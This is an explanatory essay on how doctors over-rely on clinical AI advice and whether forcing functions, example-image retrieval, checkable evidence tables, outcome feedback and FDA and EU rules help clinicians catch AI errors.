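Much of the current work on such prompts goes back to *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who called them cognitive forcing functions. They tested three versions with members of the public. Depending on the version, people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's decision, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask to see it. According to Miller's summary, the prompts slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least. Le and colleagues list extra time and lower trust as further drawbacks of such designs.

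Doctors who make a diagnosis before seeing an AI's suggestions can still abandon a correct one. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists diagnosed cases and then reviewed suggestions from an AI that presented evidence. Their accuracy rose substantially, but they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. Accuracy also rose substantially when specialists worked with the AI from the start, so the improvement didn't depend on diagnosing first.

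The paper measures the net benefit for each specialist as the share of wrong diagnoses corrected minus the share of right diagnoses overturned. This can hide a loss, because the two shares refer to different numbers of cases. Suppose AI leads two doctors to correct 30% of their wrong diagnoses and overturn 10% of their right ones:

| First diagnoses out of 100 | Corrected | Overturned | Change in right diagnoses |
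|---|---|---|---|
| 40 right, 60 wrong | 18 | 4 | +14 |
| 90 right, 10 wrong | 3 | 9 | −6 |

The net benefit is 20 points for both doctors, although the second one would have done better without the AI.

### Comparing the X-ray with known examples

Solomon and colleagues' design, 2-Factor Retrieval, shows the doctor images instead of written reasons. If the AI's diagnosis is pneumothorax (air around the lung), for example, she sees that diagnosis, her patient's X-ray, and four X-rays from other patients in whom physicians have confirmed pneumothorax. She then decides whether her patient's X-ray looks like those four. She can make this comparison without knowing how the model works, and a mismatch should alert her to a wrong diagnosis.

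The researchers tested the design with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from 14 options, with three X-rays for each type of display. The AI was right about two-thirds of them:

| Physicians' accuracy | No AI | AI diagnosis only | Saliency map | 2-Factor Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays the AI got right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| X-rays the AI got wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |
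| All X-rays (calculated from the rows above) | 38% | 52% | 52% | 55% |

Accuracy across all the X-rays was about 55% with 2-Factor Retrieval, three points higher than with the AI's diagnosis alone. The paper gives the overall accuracy as 70%, but this is close to the figure for X-rays the AI got right. Even the five-point advantage on those X-rays could easily be due to chance, since the uncertainty ranges were 57% to 81% with the examples and 51% to 76% without them.

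The examples were meant to help physicians catch errors, but when the advice was wrong, accuracy was 27% with or without them. This comparison includes only about 69 decisions for each display. Physicians without AI got only 24% of these X-rays right, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. The same was true of the primary care physicians who judged skin photographs.

The design may also share a weakness with one-sided text, because it shows only examples of the AI's diagnosis. Pneumonia and collapsed lung tissue can look alike, so a doctor might find that four X-rays of pneumonia resemble her patient's even if the patient has collapsed lung tissue. Showing four examples of the main alternative beside them would let her compare the two diagnoses. The experiment had no written explanations, so it can't show whether example images make text easier to check.

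### One wrong prediction shown in two ways

An invented case shows what these designs could add to a written explanation. A 66-year-old man has spent a week in hospital with a severe flare of arthritis, mostly in bed, and has become short of breath. The AI predicts pneumonia, but part of his right lung has collapsed because he has been breathing shallowly. A one-sided explanation might read:

> Pneumonia is likely. There is an opacity at the base of the right lung. C-reactive protein is 140 mg/L, temperature is 38.4°C and oxygen saturation is 91%. Together, these findings suggest an infection.

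A checkable layout would first ask for the doctor's own diagnosis, then show this table, in which each source is a link:

| Finding | Source | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity at the base of the right lung | Today's X-ray, region outlined | For | For |
| Right side of the diaphragm raised | Today's X-ray, region outlined | Against | For |
| C-reactive protein 140 mg/L | Today's blood test; 150 a week ago, before the breathlessness | Weakly for | Neutral |
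| Temperature 38.4°C | Nursing chart, five days ago; 36.8°C today | Neutral | Neutral |
| Oxygen saturation 91% | Today's observations | For | For |

The doctor can notice a false detail in the paragraph. For example, if she saw no opacity on the X-ray, she would know something was wrong. But every value in the paragraph is real, so checking that the details exist would tend to make the mistake look correct.

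The layout lets her see that the temperature is out of date and that the C-reactive protein was high before the chest trouble began. She can also see that the opacity and the low oxygen fit both diagnoses, while the raised diaphragm makes collapse more likely. If she had entered "collapsed lung" first, she would also have a reason to question the AI.

Some errors would not show up in either display. The layout depends on the software detecting the raised diaphragm, and if the man had a blood clot in his lung, it would not appear in either column. The two columns might even make the list of possibilities look complete. Neither display would show that the model had used a shortcut such as the word "PORTABLE".

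### Time and attention

The paragraph takes a few seconds to read, and the table takes longer. In Kornowicz's experiment, people took an average of 52 seconds per estimate with evaluative AI and 41 with the model's estimate alone. An extra 11 seconds on each of 100 X-rays would take a radiologist about 18 minutes. Le and colleagues found no significant delay, so the delay probably depends on the task and the layout, but neither experiment measured it in a clinic.

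Doctors may also not look at the explanation when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care doctors looked while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. In each of six sepsis cases, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's advice and could change the doses. The advised doses were safe in four cases and dangerously high or low in two. Four explanations appeared with the advice, including one that described in words how much better the AI rated its advice than the alternatives.

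Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a clear difference. The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often, but the researchers found no sign that the explanations were the reason. How useful the doctors said an explanation was didn't correlate with how much they looked at it.

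This is weak evidence against explanations in general. The study was too small to detect a moderate increase in attention to them, and the researchers used the same explanations for safe and unsafe advice in each case, so a doctor who read them closely would have found little to reveal the error. But the result suggests that designers shouldn't assume an alarming recommendation will prompt doctors to read the supporting text. Putting the contrary evidence next to the recommendation may be safer than putting it elsewhere on the screen.

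### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors who can't catch an error from the explanation might still learn from their patients' outcomes that the system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to the patients' actual sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

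In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
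| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive and rated the drug as more effective for them. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, so they could learn little about how these patients recovered without the drug. But this can't explain the whole result. When the drug was useless, a typical physician treated about 11 of the less sensitive patients and left 19 untreated. The treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate, yet the physicians gave the drug an average effectiveness rating of 47.

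The physicians saw only labels, so the experiment did not test written explanations. The disease was invented, so they had no medical knowledge of it to draw on, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it may have been reasonable. Even so, the physicians' ratings should have reflected the recoveries they saw. The results are a reason not to rely on experience alone to correct a persuasive system. A hospital could instead show doctors a running comparison of the system's predictions with its patients' outcomes.

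### Whether the experiments resemble clinical work

Most of these tests ask people to accept or reject an answer. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that such experiments can miss both the value and the failures of AI in clinical work. They give four reasons:

- Clinicians may rely on advice partly, by following one element of it or using it as a source of ideas.
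- The AI may have a different role in a hospital. Advice that clinicians consider carefully in an experiment is of no use if it appears after they have placed the order.
- The AI's task may be only part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis that "misleads" a doctor in an experiment might lead her to order a test that helps the patient.
- Explanations may be useful for something else, such as justifying a decision to a colleague.

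The third point applies to the chest X-ray experiment, because in practice a follow-up scan might have corrected some of the false alarms that readers accepted. But a realistic setting could also make errors worse, because a tired, busy doctor has less time to check an explanation than a volunteer does.

Their position paper offers no new data on how often simplified experiments produce wrong results. The researchers want to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic tasks, for example by having radiologists write their diagnoses freely. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did this, although they worked on published cases instead of their own patients. A useful trial of a checkable layout would also record whether doctors opened the links, which tests they ordered next and how long the whole case took.

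### What regulators ask for

Under US law, some decision support software doesn't count as a medical device and so needs no authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA's guidance on this law, revised in January 2026, recommends plain-language information about the software's inputs, its logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in validation.

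This is close to a requirement for text that clinicians can check. But software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, however well its output is explained, which rules out the chest X-ray and skin systems. Developers of software that does qualify don't have to submit evidence to the FDA that clinicians understand the text.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical ones. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover their accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.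 The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments were free to ignore the AI's labels, which suggests that being able to override a system doesn't ensure that people will notice its errors.

These duties don't apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither article of the Act requires a written reason for each prediction. Under both, people should be able to interpret the output, but neither requires developers to test whether clinicians understand an explanation or sets a minimum acceptable result.
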